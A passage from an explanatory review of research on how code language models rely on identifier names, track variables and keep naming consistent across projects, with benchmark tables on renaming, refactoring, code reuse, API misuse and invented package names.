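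Renaming hurt code search more. Each query scores 1 if the right piece of code comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, and the final score is the average over all queries. OpenAI's Text-embedding-3, which turns text and code into lists of numbers that a search tool can compare, scored 0.91 with the original names, 0.72 with placeholders and 0.47 with unrelated names. Function names seem to matter most. When Shen and colleagues changed a single name per program, changing the function's name hurt summaries most, although that name appears only about once in the function's own code.

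### Where names matter less, and two attempted remedies

In all four of these tasks the names are useful information, so a model that loses them is bound to do somewhat worse. To check whether models also rely on names they don't need, Shen and colleagues asked them for the type of a variable, such as whole number or text, in cases where nearby code already determines it. For example, a variable set to `[]` is a list, whatever its name. The test used 317 variables from 217 projects, and the models chose from 15 types. Replacing the original name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by at most about 3 points in either direction, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

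So models do not follow names blindly when the code shows the answer directly. However, the control was a mild test. Most of its variables had simple types, and it changed only one name per program, whereas the main tests changed every name that the code defined.

Shen and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of misleading names on the summarising task. In the prompt, they either showed models examples of renamed code with correct answers, or warned that the names might be false and told the models to replace them with placeholders first. Several scores on misleadingly named code improved, but they remained below the scores with the original names. They also fine-tuned three smaller models on code with placeholder names. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's score, measured by overlap with a human-written summary, rose from 12.3 to 16.0 with misleading names but fell from 22.2 to 20.7 with the original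 names. Training on an even mix of code with original and placeholder names preserved more of the ordinary performance but improved scores on misleading names less.

These were modest attempts on old models, and nobody trained a model on misleading names themselves. A programmer who distrusts the names in a file can more simply have an ordinary program replace them all with placeholders before a model reads it. On the completion task, that would have raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 57% to 89%, but it also removes the accurate names.

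Evidence on newer models is limited. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed deliberately scrambled code.

### Tracing code without the names

Names ought to help a model summarise code but should not affect its predictions of the code's output. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) compared the two tasks using classes from the benchmark ClassEval, whose names are long and descriptive, and contest solutions from LiveCodeBench, where the median variable name has two characters.

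Summaries of the ClassEval code got much worse when the names were obscured. GPT-4o's score for whole classes, with GPT-4o itself as the judge, dropped from 87 to 59, and DeepSeek V3's from 88 to 77. GPT-4o recognized one class as the game Minesweeper when it had the original names, but with the names obscured it described updates to a grid line by line and never named the game. On the contest solutions its score fell only from 73 to 70, since the original names, such as `a` and `n`, already carried little information.

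For output prediction, Le, Pham and colleagues kept only programs with many branches, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. They renamed the identifiers in each program in four ways: with placeholders, with look-alike strings of the letter l and the digit 1, with terms from another field (such as `adrenaline`), and with misleading names (such as `compute_max` for a function that adds). The prompt told the models to think step by step. These are the LiveCodeBench results, in percent.

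| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Another field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

The paper describes double-digit drops for nearly all models, but only 6 of these 16 comparisons show one. More surprisingly, misleading names did the least harm, lowering scores by about 3 points on average, compared with 7 for placeholders and 14 for look-alikes. On the ClassEval programs, misleading names and placeholders both lowered scores by about 4 points. This reverses the order in Face/Off, probably because of the task. A model that traces a program line by line can use `compute_max` as a label like any other, while a model that has to state or guess a function's purpose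 uses it as a description. Look-alike names such as `l1l1` and `l11l` are easy to confuse, so that column measures how well models keep names straight more than how much they rely on a name's meaning.

Placeholder names lower the models' scores, which is odd if the models trace the code. Le, Pham and colleagues suspected that familiar names help a model recall a solution it has seen, along with its published output. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs that led to different outputs, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. On the LiveCodeBench programs, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading names. Llama 4 Maverick did so 9, 5 and 3 times. The old output was not in the prompt, so the natural explanation is that the models recalled it, and did so less often when the names changed.

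They conclude that such benchmarks partly reward recall, and recommend testing on renamed code with new inputs. GPT-5.2's fall to 76% on renamed CRUXEval functions fits that advice. But recall cannot account for all of the losses. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench and gave one only twice on ClassEval, where its score still fell from 90% to 69% with look-alike names.

### How a network can connect a name to a value

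A conventional computer stores a variable's value at an address in memory and looks it up there. A language model has no built-in table for this, so it has to learn some equivalent. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied how a small model learns to do this on programs whose names serve only as labels. This is a shortened example.

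```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a question about the value of `z`, which is 8. The full programs have 16 assignments followed by a question, and the answer lies one to four steps back. The names are random single letters, so they give no hint, and other chains of assignments serve as distractions. The model had 37.8 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and was trained on 450,000 of these programs.

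The model improved in jumps. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then rose to 56% as the model learned a shortcut, answering with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This worked because long chains in these programs usually start near the top. Much later in training, accuracy rose above 99.9% on programs the model had not seen, regardless of where the answer appeared or how long the chain was.

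Wu and colleagues studied how the final model worked by running each program alongside a copy with a different starting number, say 5 instead of 8. They then copied a piece of the model's internal state from the second run into the first. If the answer changed to 5, that piece was carrying the value. The pieces that mattered lay along the chain of assignments. All the models here are transformers, which have attention heads that copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Heads in the middle layers copied the 8 from `b = 8` to the `b` in `q = b`, and from there to the `q` in `z = q`. Heads in the last layer then copied it to the end of the question. One head worked on both the second and third steps, so the model was reusing a procedure instead of learning each chain length separately.

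The model also encoded names and values separately. Swapping only the part of the internal state that encoded numbers changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the part that encoded names did so in 87%.

The network kept its old shortcut after learning the step-by-step lookup. When the answer was on the first line, the first layers usually copied the number straight to the end of the question, and the network used the lookup only where the shortcut would have failed. For four-step chains, the interventions could not trace the value after the second step, so the explanation is incomplete there. Still, the experiment shows that a network can learn to treat names as labels, and that learning a rule does not necessarily remove an earlier shortcut. A commercial model learns from code whose names are nearly always accurate, so guessing from names is a far better shortcut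 than guessing from line numbers. That shortcut may well survive too, though Wu and colleagues did not test commercial models.

In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) offer a reason why models learn late to look up a variable's definition. Early in training, punctuation and other local patterns are so frequent that they dominate the error signal the model learns from. Attention settles on these patterns, and the link between a variable and its definition gets too little signal to improve. In a small model trained on artificial code, blocking the signal from punctuation made the lookup appear sooner, and adding noise to the signal from variables delayed it.

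Zhao and Du then tested larger models on real code by hiding one use of a variable, as in `return a + <VAR>`, and asking for the missing name. In Python, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B got 89% right, while Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, got 34%. Part of the difference may come from the test format, because Qwen2.5-Coder's training included filling gaps in code. Zhao and Du also switched off the eight attention heads that linked uses most strongly to definitions. Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell to 85%, compared with 88% when they switched off eight random heads. So these heads matter, but most of the ability lies elsewhere or has a backup. Fine-tuning aimed at the same heads raised the score from 89.0% to 90.9%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 89.3%.

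Asking a model to fill in a hidden variable name tests its use of names both as labels and as hints. The model can find a hidden `i` in `prices[<VAR>]` by working out which variable holds a position, or by knowing that programmers often write `i` there.

### What models track about a variable besides its name

Programmers recognise a variable's purpose from how it changes. A variable that adds up values in a loop is a gatherer, one that counts through a range is a stepper, and one that keeps the best value so far is a most-wanted holder. These are three of eleven roles that the computer scientist Jorma Sajaniemi defined in research on how people learn to program. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* uses the roles to test whether models represent a variable's behaviour separately from its name. The paper introduces rules that find the roles automatically, applies them to 126,926 files in five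 programming languages, and trains simple classifiers to read a variable's role from the internal activity of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

The team measured how often a classifier gave a higher score to a variable with the role than to a similar one without it, where guessing gives 50%. After they replaced the variable's name with a neutral one, the classifiers still scored about 88%, a drop of at most 1.7 points. A classifier that used only the name's spelling fell from 60% to 49%. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about a variable's role that hardly depends on its name, though the team did not change the other names in the program.

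The models' information about variable roles is imprecise. When an edit removed a variable's role, for instance by breaking the comparison in a search for a maximum, the classifiers usually scored the original above the edited version, but they still labelled about 70% of the edited variables as having the role. It is also unclear how much the models use this information. Removing role-related features from the smallest model's activity made the role disappear from its code in 41 of 91 cases, but only 2 of those 41 programs passed their tests, which looks more like general damage to the model than control over one concept.

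Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, examined what happens inside a model when a name or comment contradicts the code. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions: one where words and code agree, one with a false word (such as "odd" for "even") and one with altered code under the old words. Four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted the functions' outputs, and their accuracy was on average 40 percentage points lower when words and code disagreed. In these cases, up to 49% of a model's answers matched what the false words implied, which suggests that the models were following the words. The results overstate how often such errors would occur in ordinary code, because they kept only functions whose conflict misled at least one of the four models.

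Copying internal states between the versions, much as Wu and colleagues did, showed where the false word took effect. Its influence was strongest at the word in the first layers, then at a few code tokens in the middle layers, such as the 0 in a test for even numbers, and finally at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The method locates the influence but does not explain why the model follows the word in some functions and the code in others.

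### Why relying on names can be reasonable

Names are evidence about what code does, and good readers use them. In real projects, a function called `cheapest_at_least` nearly always finds the cheapest item that meets some minimum. People rely on names too. In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, 88 Java developers found a fault in a program's logic about 14% faster with descriptive names than with short ones, but had no such advantage when they only had to find a syntax error. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six methods from production code, with either the original variable names or single letters. The original names helped in three methods, but in the other three they were so poor that single letters did no worse. Avidan's thesis on the same experiment reports that misleading names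 could cause readers to make errors. So people show the same pattern that Face/Off found in models, where a false name is worse than none.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and Maurer (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, similarly found that the parts of code a language model predicted least well tended to be those where programmers' brain signals showed confusion.

Two studies have also tested people and models on the same renamed functions. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) tested how well 50 computer science undergraduates could predict the outputs of short Python and JavaScript functions. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) then tested seven small models on the same 20 functions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the students and the two best models.

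| Reader | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |

Both models lost almost nothing when the names became uninformative and 11 to 12 points when they became misleading. The students as a whole did almost as well without the original names, though they took longer. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen stress that the most experienced students did better with misleading names, which no model did, and take this as a sign that experts read structure. But that group was small. The percentages are consistent with 17 right answers out of 42 and 15 out of 27, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison suggests that these models rely on names more than students do when tracing code,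 but the result can't be extended to professional programmers or large models.

Using names is reasonable, so a drop in accuracy after renaming does not establish over-reliance unless three other conditions hold. First, the code the model sees must be enough to determine the answer without the name. Second, the model must be able to find the answer without the name, which can be tested with placeholders. Third, a false name must lead the model to the answer that the name implies, instead of just making it fail more often. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 come close to meeting all three conditions when they choose between two descriptions. They were right 99% of the time with placeholders, and every mistake they made with misleading names was to choose the description that matched those names. The main doubt is about the first condition, because some of the functions call code that the model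 cannot see. The completion results also fall short on the first condition, and the output predictions in *When Names Disappear* fall short on the third, since misleading names there did no more harm than placeholders.

By this standard, older models relied too much on names when judging what a function is for. The evidence that they also did so when tracing a program's execution comes mainly from small models. Nobody seems to have published the comparison of placeholder names with misleading names that would show whether the strongest models of late 2026 do the same.

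Whether a model should follow the code over the name depends on the task. If someone asks what `highest_below` returns, the answer depends only on the code. If someone asks for a review or a set of tests, the name may be correct and the code may be wrong, so it is useful to report the conflict. When Abdelsalam and colleagues had their four models write tests for functions with such a conflict, between 18% and 42% of the checks were written for the behavior that the false words implied. Those checks fail when run, which alerts the programmer. Up to 15% of the checks used inputs for which the words and the code give the same result, so they pass and leave the conflict hidden.

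## Keeping names consistent across a whole program

A model that writes code has to choose names as well as interpret them, and the names it chooses have to be consistent with files it may never have opened. Suppose a shop's project keeps `cheapest_at_least` in `pricing.py`. New code can go wrong in three ways.

A model may use a name that doesn't refer to anything. If it calls `pricing.cheapest_above(stock, 4)` and no such function exists, the program stops with an error when it reaches that line. The same thing may also have several names. If the lower limit is `floor` in `pricing.py`, `min_price` in the checkout code and `lower_limit` in the reports, the program still runs, but a programmer who searches for `floor` misses the other two. Finally, a name may break the project's conventions. `cheapestAtLeast` is a valid Python name, but it looks out of place in a project whose other functions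 separate words with underscores.

Using an undefined name is the only naming inconsistency that makes a program incorrect. Compilers for languages such as Java reject undefined names before the program runs. Python has no such step, so programmers rely on a linter, a program that checks source text for likely errors and violations of simple style conventions. Neither a compiler nor a linter can detect that `floor` and `min_price` mean the same thing.

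### Names that refer to nothing

*Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) collected 587,568 ordinary coding conversations with ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, and ran standard linters on the code. In the models' first answers, 83.4% of Python snippets broke the naming rules of the linter Pylint. Undefined variables appeared in 30.8% of Python snippets and 75.3% of JavaScript snippets.

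ESLint, the linter used for JavaScript, can flag code that would run correctly, so these figures do not mean that three quarters of the JavaScript would fail. It checks only the snippet, so when someone pastes in a function and asks for a repair, it reports every name defined elsewhere in their file as undefined. It also reports names that the browser supplies, such as `document`, as undefined unless its settings list them, and web design was the most common topic in the conversations. The C++ results probably have a similar problem. The most common message there, on 41.1% of snippets, is about missing header files, but the checker issues it whenever it can't find a header on the machine running the check, even if the code includes the right one.

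The 83.4% mostly reflects style. Pylint's default settings require capitals for a constant at the top level of a file, so a short script that begins `floor = 4` breaks the rule, though many programmers would write it that way in a quick example. Pylint also checks the name of the file, which a chat snippet doesn't have until someone saves it. Zhong and colleagues cite a study of human-written notebooks in which bad names made up 27.7% of the convention messages. That is a share of messages, not programs, so comparing the two figures can't show whether people do better.

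The trend within conversations is more informative, because the linter's settings stay the same throughout. In conversations with at least five related answers, the share of Python snippets with an undefined variable rose from 23.5% in the first answer to 32.8% in the fifth. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as trouble keeping track of variables. The rise may also occur because later answers contain only the code that changed and omit earlier definitions. Among 383 exchanges in which a follow-up message resolved a syntax error, 11% of the users had asked for the full code, which suggests that partial answers were common.

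Projects that have to compile give clearer evidence. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) found that undeclared functions, variables and data fields were a frequent cause of compile errors when models wrote changes for open-source projects. In one case, models used `hashtable_size` and `hashtable.entries`, neither of which appeared in the files they had received. Both are sensible names for parts of a hash table, as one would expect from pattern-based generation. Models invent library functions in the same way, but the remedy for those is to check the library's documentation.

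Sometimes a name exists but the code can't access it. *Refactoring with LLMs* (2025) describes a DeepSeek rewrite for the Java project JUnit that called `assertNotNull` without importing it. Other rewrites failed because they defined the same method or variable twice in the same scope.

Models make these mistakes partly because they are given only a fraction of a project. In the benchmark from *Enhancing Project-Specific Code Completion by Inferring Internal API Information* (2025), projects average 197 files and about 24,000 lines. The model has to complete a line that uses code from another file. If that line is the file's first use of the code, the benchmark also hides the import statement, so the model has to use the surrounding code to infer what the project offers.

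Search tools can fetch the missing files, but they mostly look for similar wording. *ProjAgent* (2026) points out that the helper a new function needs may have no words in common with it. A model writing `refund_customer` might need `reverse_ledger_entry`, which a search for "refund" won't return. The model then invents a plausible name or writes a duplicate helper.

### One rename in three files

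Renaming shows most clearly how an edit in one file can break another. Here the shop's project uses `cheapest_at_least` in three places.

```python
# pricing.py
def cheapest_at_least(prices, floor): ...
def dearest_up_to(prices, ceiling): ...

# checkout.py
from pricing import cheapest_at_least
def best_offer(stock):
    return cheapest_at_least(stock, 4)

# reports.py
import pricing
RULES = {"budget": "cheapest_at_least", "luxury": "dearest_up_to"}
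def run_rule(rule, prices, limit):
    return getattr(pricing, RULES[rule])(prices, limit)
```

Someone renames the function to `lowest_from`. A code editor's rename command uses a symbol index, which records the definition that each use of a name refers to. The command changes the definition in `pricing.py` and the import and call in `checkout.py`. In `reports.py` the old name appears only inside a string, which the index doesn't link to the function, so the command leaves it unchanged unless the programmer also asks for a search of strings.

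| Place left unchanged | When the mistake comes to light |
|---|---|
| Import in `checkout.py` | As soon as anything loads the file, or earlier if someone runs a linter |
| Call in `checkout.py` | When `best_offer` runs, or earlier if someone runs a linter |
| String in `reports.py` | Only when someone runs the "budget" rule |

A test of the "luxury" rule still passes, and the linter reports nothing because any text is valid in a string. A text search for the old name would find the string, but it would also return matches that should not change, and it would miss names built from parts, as in `"cheapest_" + mode`. A safe rename therefore takes an index, a text search, and a decision about each search match.

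A model that edits files directly has no index. It can change only the files it has opened and miss the rest, or it can run a search-and-replace over the whole project and change too much. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) similarly distinguishes mechanical refactoring (improving the structure of code without changing its behaviour), which follows a fixed specification, from a model's refactoring, which is only a candidate until someone has established that it suits the rest of the project.

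### Renaming a concept

Developers often rename several related things together. In *Propagating Developer Intent through Agentic Coordinated Refactoring*, Bellur, Ullah and colleagues (2026) analysed 609,000 commits (recorded sets of changes) from 100 Java projects and found that 57% of renames were made alongside others. The average group had 5 renames across 4 files, and the largest had 919 renames. Thirty developers who had just done such work estimated that it took 34 minutes on average, and one admitted leaving the old name in a few places.

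One of their examples comes from Apache Flink, a data-processing system whose developers changed the concept "join hint" to "query hint". The commit renamed 24 items, such as `capitalizeJoinHints`, and changed 280 places in 39 files. The text `joinHint` occurs in 585 places, so a blind replacement would have altered about 300 that the developer left alone. These included public methods such as `getAllJoinHints`, which other people's code may call. Bellur and colleagues gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It renamed 6 of the 24 items and edited 4 of the 39 files.

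They then built a benchmark of 157 groups of renames from commits after May 2025. Each system received one rename from each group and had to find the others. Precision is the percentage of a system's renames that the developers also made, and recall is the percentage of the developers' renames that the system found.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt only | 60 | 22 |
| Codex agent with GPT-5.4-mini | 28 | 73 |
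| OpenCode agent with Qwen3.6 | 25 | 71 |
| OpenCode agent with o4-mini | 10 | 43 |
| CoRenameAgent with o4-mini | 45 | 53 |

Without access to the rest of the project, GPT-5 was fairly accurate but missed most of the names in the group. Agents that could explore the project found far more, but also renamed many they should have left alone. In one case, OpenCode made over 3,700 unnecessary renames by replacing `doc` with `document` throughout a project.

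CoRenameAgent, the researchers' own system, infers a written rule from the first rename, proposes more renames to a developer, and narrows the rule whenever the developer rejects one. The editor's rename command then makes the changes. Much of the system's lead in the table comes from feedback that the other agents did not get, because a simulated developer accepted or rejected each of its proposals by checking the answer key. In a test on about half of the groups, a version without feedback had a precision of 11%, about the same as OpenCode with the same model. Adding feedback alone raised this to 20%, and also updating the rule after each rejection raised it to 47%.

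Poor reasoning does not fully explain the low precision, because the first rename does not show how far the developer means to go. Changing one `JoinHint` to `QueryHint` does not indicate that the model should leave public methods unchanged. The answer key also counts a sensible rename as an error if the developers made it in a later commit or never got round to it.

Bellur and colleagues also gave Claude Code a tool that calls the editor's rename command, which updates every use of an item. The model still had to choose which items to rename, and on ten other Flink renames it found only 27% of the items it should have renamed, with a precision of 21%.

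### Large refactorings with full instructions

Models do much better when someone writes the intention down. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 large refactorings from open-source projects in six languages, in which the original developers had changed 91.5 files on average. The agent received a detailed description of each refactoring. The researchers then checked whether the project's tests still passed and what share of about 80 rules the agent's code satisfied, such as the absence of an old name or the presence of a new pattern. A change that broke the tests scored zero overall. These are the averages, in percent.

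| Model | Changes that kept the tests passing | Rules satisfied | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 47.0 | 70.4 | 34.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 67.0 | 32.1 |

The weaker models followed the instructions fairly well but broke more code. In the cases that Thillen and colleagues examined by hand, GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands over many files. In the Java testing library Mockito, Sonnet satisfied 99% of the rules, but the project no longer built. Sonnet broke more code even though it ran tests more often than GPT-5.2 did.

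Search-and-replace is sometimes the better method. In one Go project, the task was to replace `interface{}` with its newer synonym `any`. Sonnet 4.5 replaced every occurrence with one command and everything worked, while GPT-5.2 used a more selective tool and missed three. Replacing every occurrence was safe because `interface{}` means the same thing wherever it occurs in Go code, which isn't guaranteed for a word like `doc`.

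A model can also get full marks for an incomplete rename, because a rule that requires a new pattern is satisfied once the pattern appears anywhere. In the database tool Bytebase, the developers had renamed the constants for the web interface's page addresses in 51 files, but Sonnet got full marks after changing 43. The same refactoring moved some page names from hard-coded strings into shared constants. This protects against the mistake in `reports.py`, since a symbol index can find the uses of a constant but not of a string.

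Models do worse when they have to decide what to rename. For Mockito, a second version of the task said only "Improve internal organization and naming." The developers had divided one large package into five and renamed several core classes. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 mostly corrected spelling mistakes in class names, whether or not they wrote a plan first. Across the benchmark, no model scored above 8% when it worked from such a short description without planning. GPT-5.2 reached 15.1% when it planned first, and 20.6% when a model that had the full description chose the closest of several plans. Because the score is based on matching the original developers, models also lose points for other reasonable choices.

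*SWE-Refactor* (Xu, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested the agent GPT-5.1-Codex on a sample of 200 Java refactorings and found that it also had difficulty with combined changes. It completed 82.6% of the single-step refactorings but only 13 of the 33 that combined two steps, such as moving a method to another class and renaming it. Moving a method, like renaming it, changes how the rest of the project has to refer to it. In most failures, the agent did only one of the two steps or made a different change. Only four cases in the sample combined a move with a rename, so the result is weak evidence about renaming by itself. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

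### Writing the same helper twice

An agent that overlooks or ignores an existing function may write a copy under a new name. Suppose an agent adds `find_min_price_above` to the checkout code, which does the same search as `cheapest_at_least`. Both functions stop with an error when no price is high enough. If a programmer later adds a check for this case to only one of them, the other still fails.

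*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens across 75 chains of five tasks in established Python libraries. Each task builds on code the agent wrote for the earlier ones, but the agent starts each task in a new session with no memory of the previous ones. A reference solution determines which existing functions the agent should call. The task description lists the functions the agent wrote in earlier sessions and encourages their use, but it never names the library's own functions.

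DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called 69 to 76% of the library functions in the reference solution, depending on the agent software used with it. GPT-5.6 Terra called about 62%, and Qwen3.7-Plus about half. A good solution can call different functions from the reference, so not every omission is a fault.

Duplication is a better sign of trouble. Ma and colleagues counted an existing function as rewritten if the agent's code did not call it but called at least 80% of the functions it calls. The share of chains containing such a copy rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed. The measure covers only functions that call at least three others, so it would miss a copy of a function as small as `cheapest_at_least`.

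Agents' failure to look at existing functions explains part of this. On average, they opened 83.6% of the relevant library functions during the first task and 35.4% during the fifth. Their use of library functions fell much less, perhaps because they copied calls from their own earlier code. They read nearly all of their own functions every time, yet the share they called dropped from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth, so better search would not have helped there.

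In a test with Qwen3.7-Plus, the agent called 30.0% of its own earlier functions when the prompt did not mention them, 67.8% when it listed their names, inputs and purposes, and 29.2% when it contained their complete source code. With the source code, the agent tended to rewrite the logic instead of importing it, and by the end 94.7% of the chains contained a rewritten function. Only the list came with an explicit encouragement to reuse the functions, which may account for some of its benefit.

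### Following the project's conventions

Large-scale evidence suggests that AI tools reinforce common naming conventions. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) compared public GitHub projects created in September 2025 in six programming languages. It separated projects with at least one commit message mentioning ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek from projects with none. Names were longer in the projects that mentioned these tools in all six languages. Python function names averaged 16.0 characters in those projects and 13.7 in the others. The projects that mentioned the tools also followed each language's usual style more closely. In Python, 80.2% of their function names used underscores, compared with 73.2% in the other projects. In TypeScript, where programmers usually mark a new word with a capital letter, 74.4% of names followed that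 convention, compared with 60.9%.

Naming has also become more uniform across projects. Measured on 27 features of names, Python projects created in mid-2025 differed from each other about 20% less on average than those created in early 2023. The difference between projects has also shrunk recently in the other languages, though the timing varies. None of this proves that AI tools are the cause. People who mention a tool in their commits may differ from others in many ways, and some who don't mention one will have used one.

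Results from quality checkers are less favorable, though they come from older models. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, counted code smells, which are signs that code will be hard to maintain. Java programs by ChatGPT, Codex, Gemini Pro and Falcon had 63% more of them on average than the reference solutions. Those references came from textbooks and highly rated Stack Overflow answers, so they are probably tidier than most working code. The count also covers much more than names.

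A variable name can be typical of the language without fitting a particular project. A model that sees only one function can learn what programmers in general would call something. Bagade, Baraya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Variable Name Repair*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to restore a hidden variable name in a C++ function, and its exact matches rose from 6.1% to 43.1%. Before fine-tuning, it tended to suggest generic names such as `data` and `value`. But a model can't learn from one function that the rest of the project uses `floor` where most programmers would use `minimum`.

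In one CodeTaste task, the developers of Amazon's command-line tool had replaced an outside testing package with Python's built-in equivalent. Their test files import it through the project, with `from tests import mock`. When told only to update the test dependencies, Sonnet 4.5 correctly changed 144 of the 178 test files, but it wrote `from unittest import mock`, the standard form in Python. Its code satisfied 15.6% of the rules, a penalty that Thillen and colleagues call a bit harsh, since the imports work. Even with detailed instructions, neither Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT-5.2 used the import the project prefers.

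## Library contracts: existence, version, preconditions and call order

A model can look up a project's own names in the project's files, but a library's contract is mostly stated in the library's documentation. The table shows six ways to break the contract of `bisect_left`, roughly from easiest to hardest to notice.

| Breach | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The function does not exist | `from bisect import bisect_floor` | The program stops as soon as it loads the file |
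| The arguments are wrong | `bisect_left(floor, prices)` | The program stops when it reaches the call |
| The call belongs to another version | `bisect_left(prices, floor, key=abs)` in Python 3.9 | The program stops, but only with an older Python |
| A precondition does not hold | `prices` is unsorted | The function may return the wrong price |
| The calls come in the wrong order | The program sorts `prices` after the search | The function returns the wrong price for some lists |
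| A later step no longer fits an earlier result | Other code adds a cheaper price between the search and `prices[i]` | The function can return a price below the floor |

The `key` parameter was added in Python 3.10, so a call that uses it can work on the programmer's computer and fail on a customer's if it runs an older Python. Calls made in the wrong order are harder to notice, because they often give the right answer. This code sorts the list too late.

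```python
i = bisect_left(prices, floor)
prices.sort()
return prices[i]
```

With a floor of 4, the search returns 2 for [3, 1, 9, 5], and position 2 of the sorted list happens to hold the correct answer, 5. For [5, 9, 3], the search returns 0, so the function returns 3, which is below the floor.

Researchers usually call such breaches API misuse. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a library or web service offers to other programs. In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025) define misuse as use that violates the documented contract or commonly expected constraints. They note that it may cause subtly wrong behaviour without an immediate failure.

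### Why loud errors are easier to repair

A loud error stops the program with a message that often contains most of the fix. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such messages help. Its benchmark has 328 Python problems, each of which specifies a library version and depends on something that changed between versions. In one, the model has to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, which the problem did not allow for that version. The test failed with a message that named the two parameters to use instead, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

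The best models of mid-2025 solved 48 to 51% of the problems at the first attempt. Each model then got the error from one test and retried the problems it had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 11 percentage points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 17 and GPT-4.1 nano 34. With this feedback, GPT-4.1 nano scored 68%, above the full-sized GPT-4.1 at 63%.

When a contract is broken without an error, a model has nothing to react to. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, a paper from November 2026, cites research showing that web services, which programs call over the internet, often accept queries they do not understand and still return the code for success. It also cites research showing that agents invent values mainly when nothing signals a failure. The paper proposes sending extra queries whose results must agree with the first. For example, if a shop's service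 ignores price filters, it returns the whole stock both for items under £5 and for items at £5 or more, so the two counts add up to twice the total instead of the total.

Silent breaches are also likely to be missing from the statistics. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) collected problems from project histories, conversations with AI models and interviews with developers. The most common API problems were choosing the wrong function (36 cases) and calling the right one with the wrong arguments (32). But the collection includes only problems that somebody noticed.

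### Packages that do not exist

Python and JavaScript programmers install most libraries as packages from two public registries, PyPI and npm. Models sometimes recommend packages that are in neither registry. In a commonly cited study, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned and 21.7% of those that open-source models mentioned did not exist.

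Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries in November. The table shows the percentage of package mentions that referred to invented packages.

| Model | Overall | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
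| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 |

These rates are about level with those of the commercial models of 2024, and real progress may be smaller than they suggest, because Churilov removed false alarms that the 2024 method probably counted, such as `import sklearn`, which correctly loads the package scikit-learn. With a method closer to the original, the new rates were 4.6 to 6.1%. The test does not show the large gap between open and commercial models, but DeepSeek V3.2 is the only open-weight model in it, and Churilov warns that smaller open-weight models may still do much worse.

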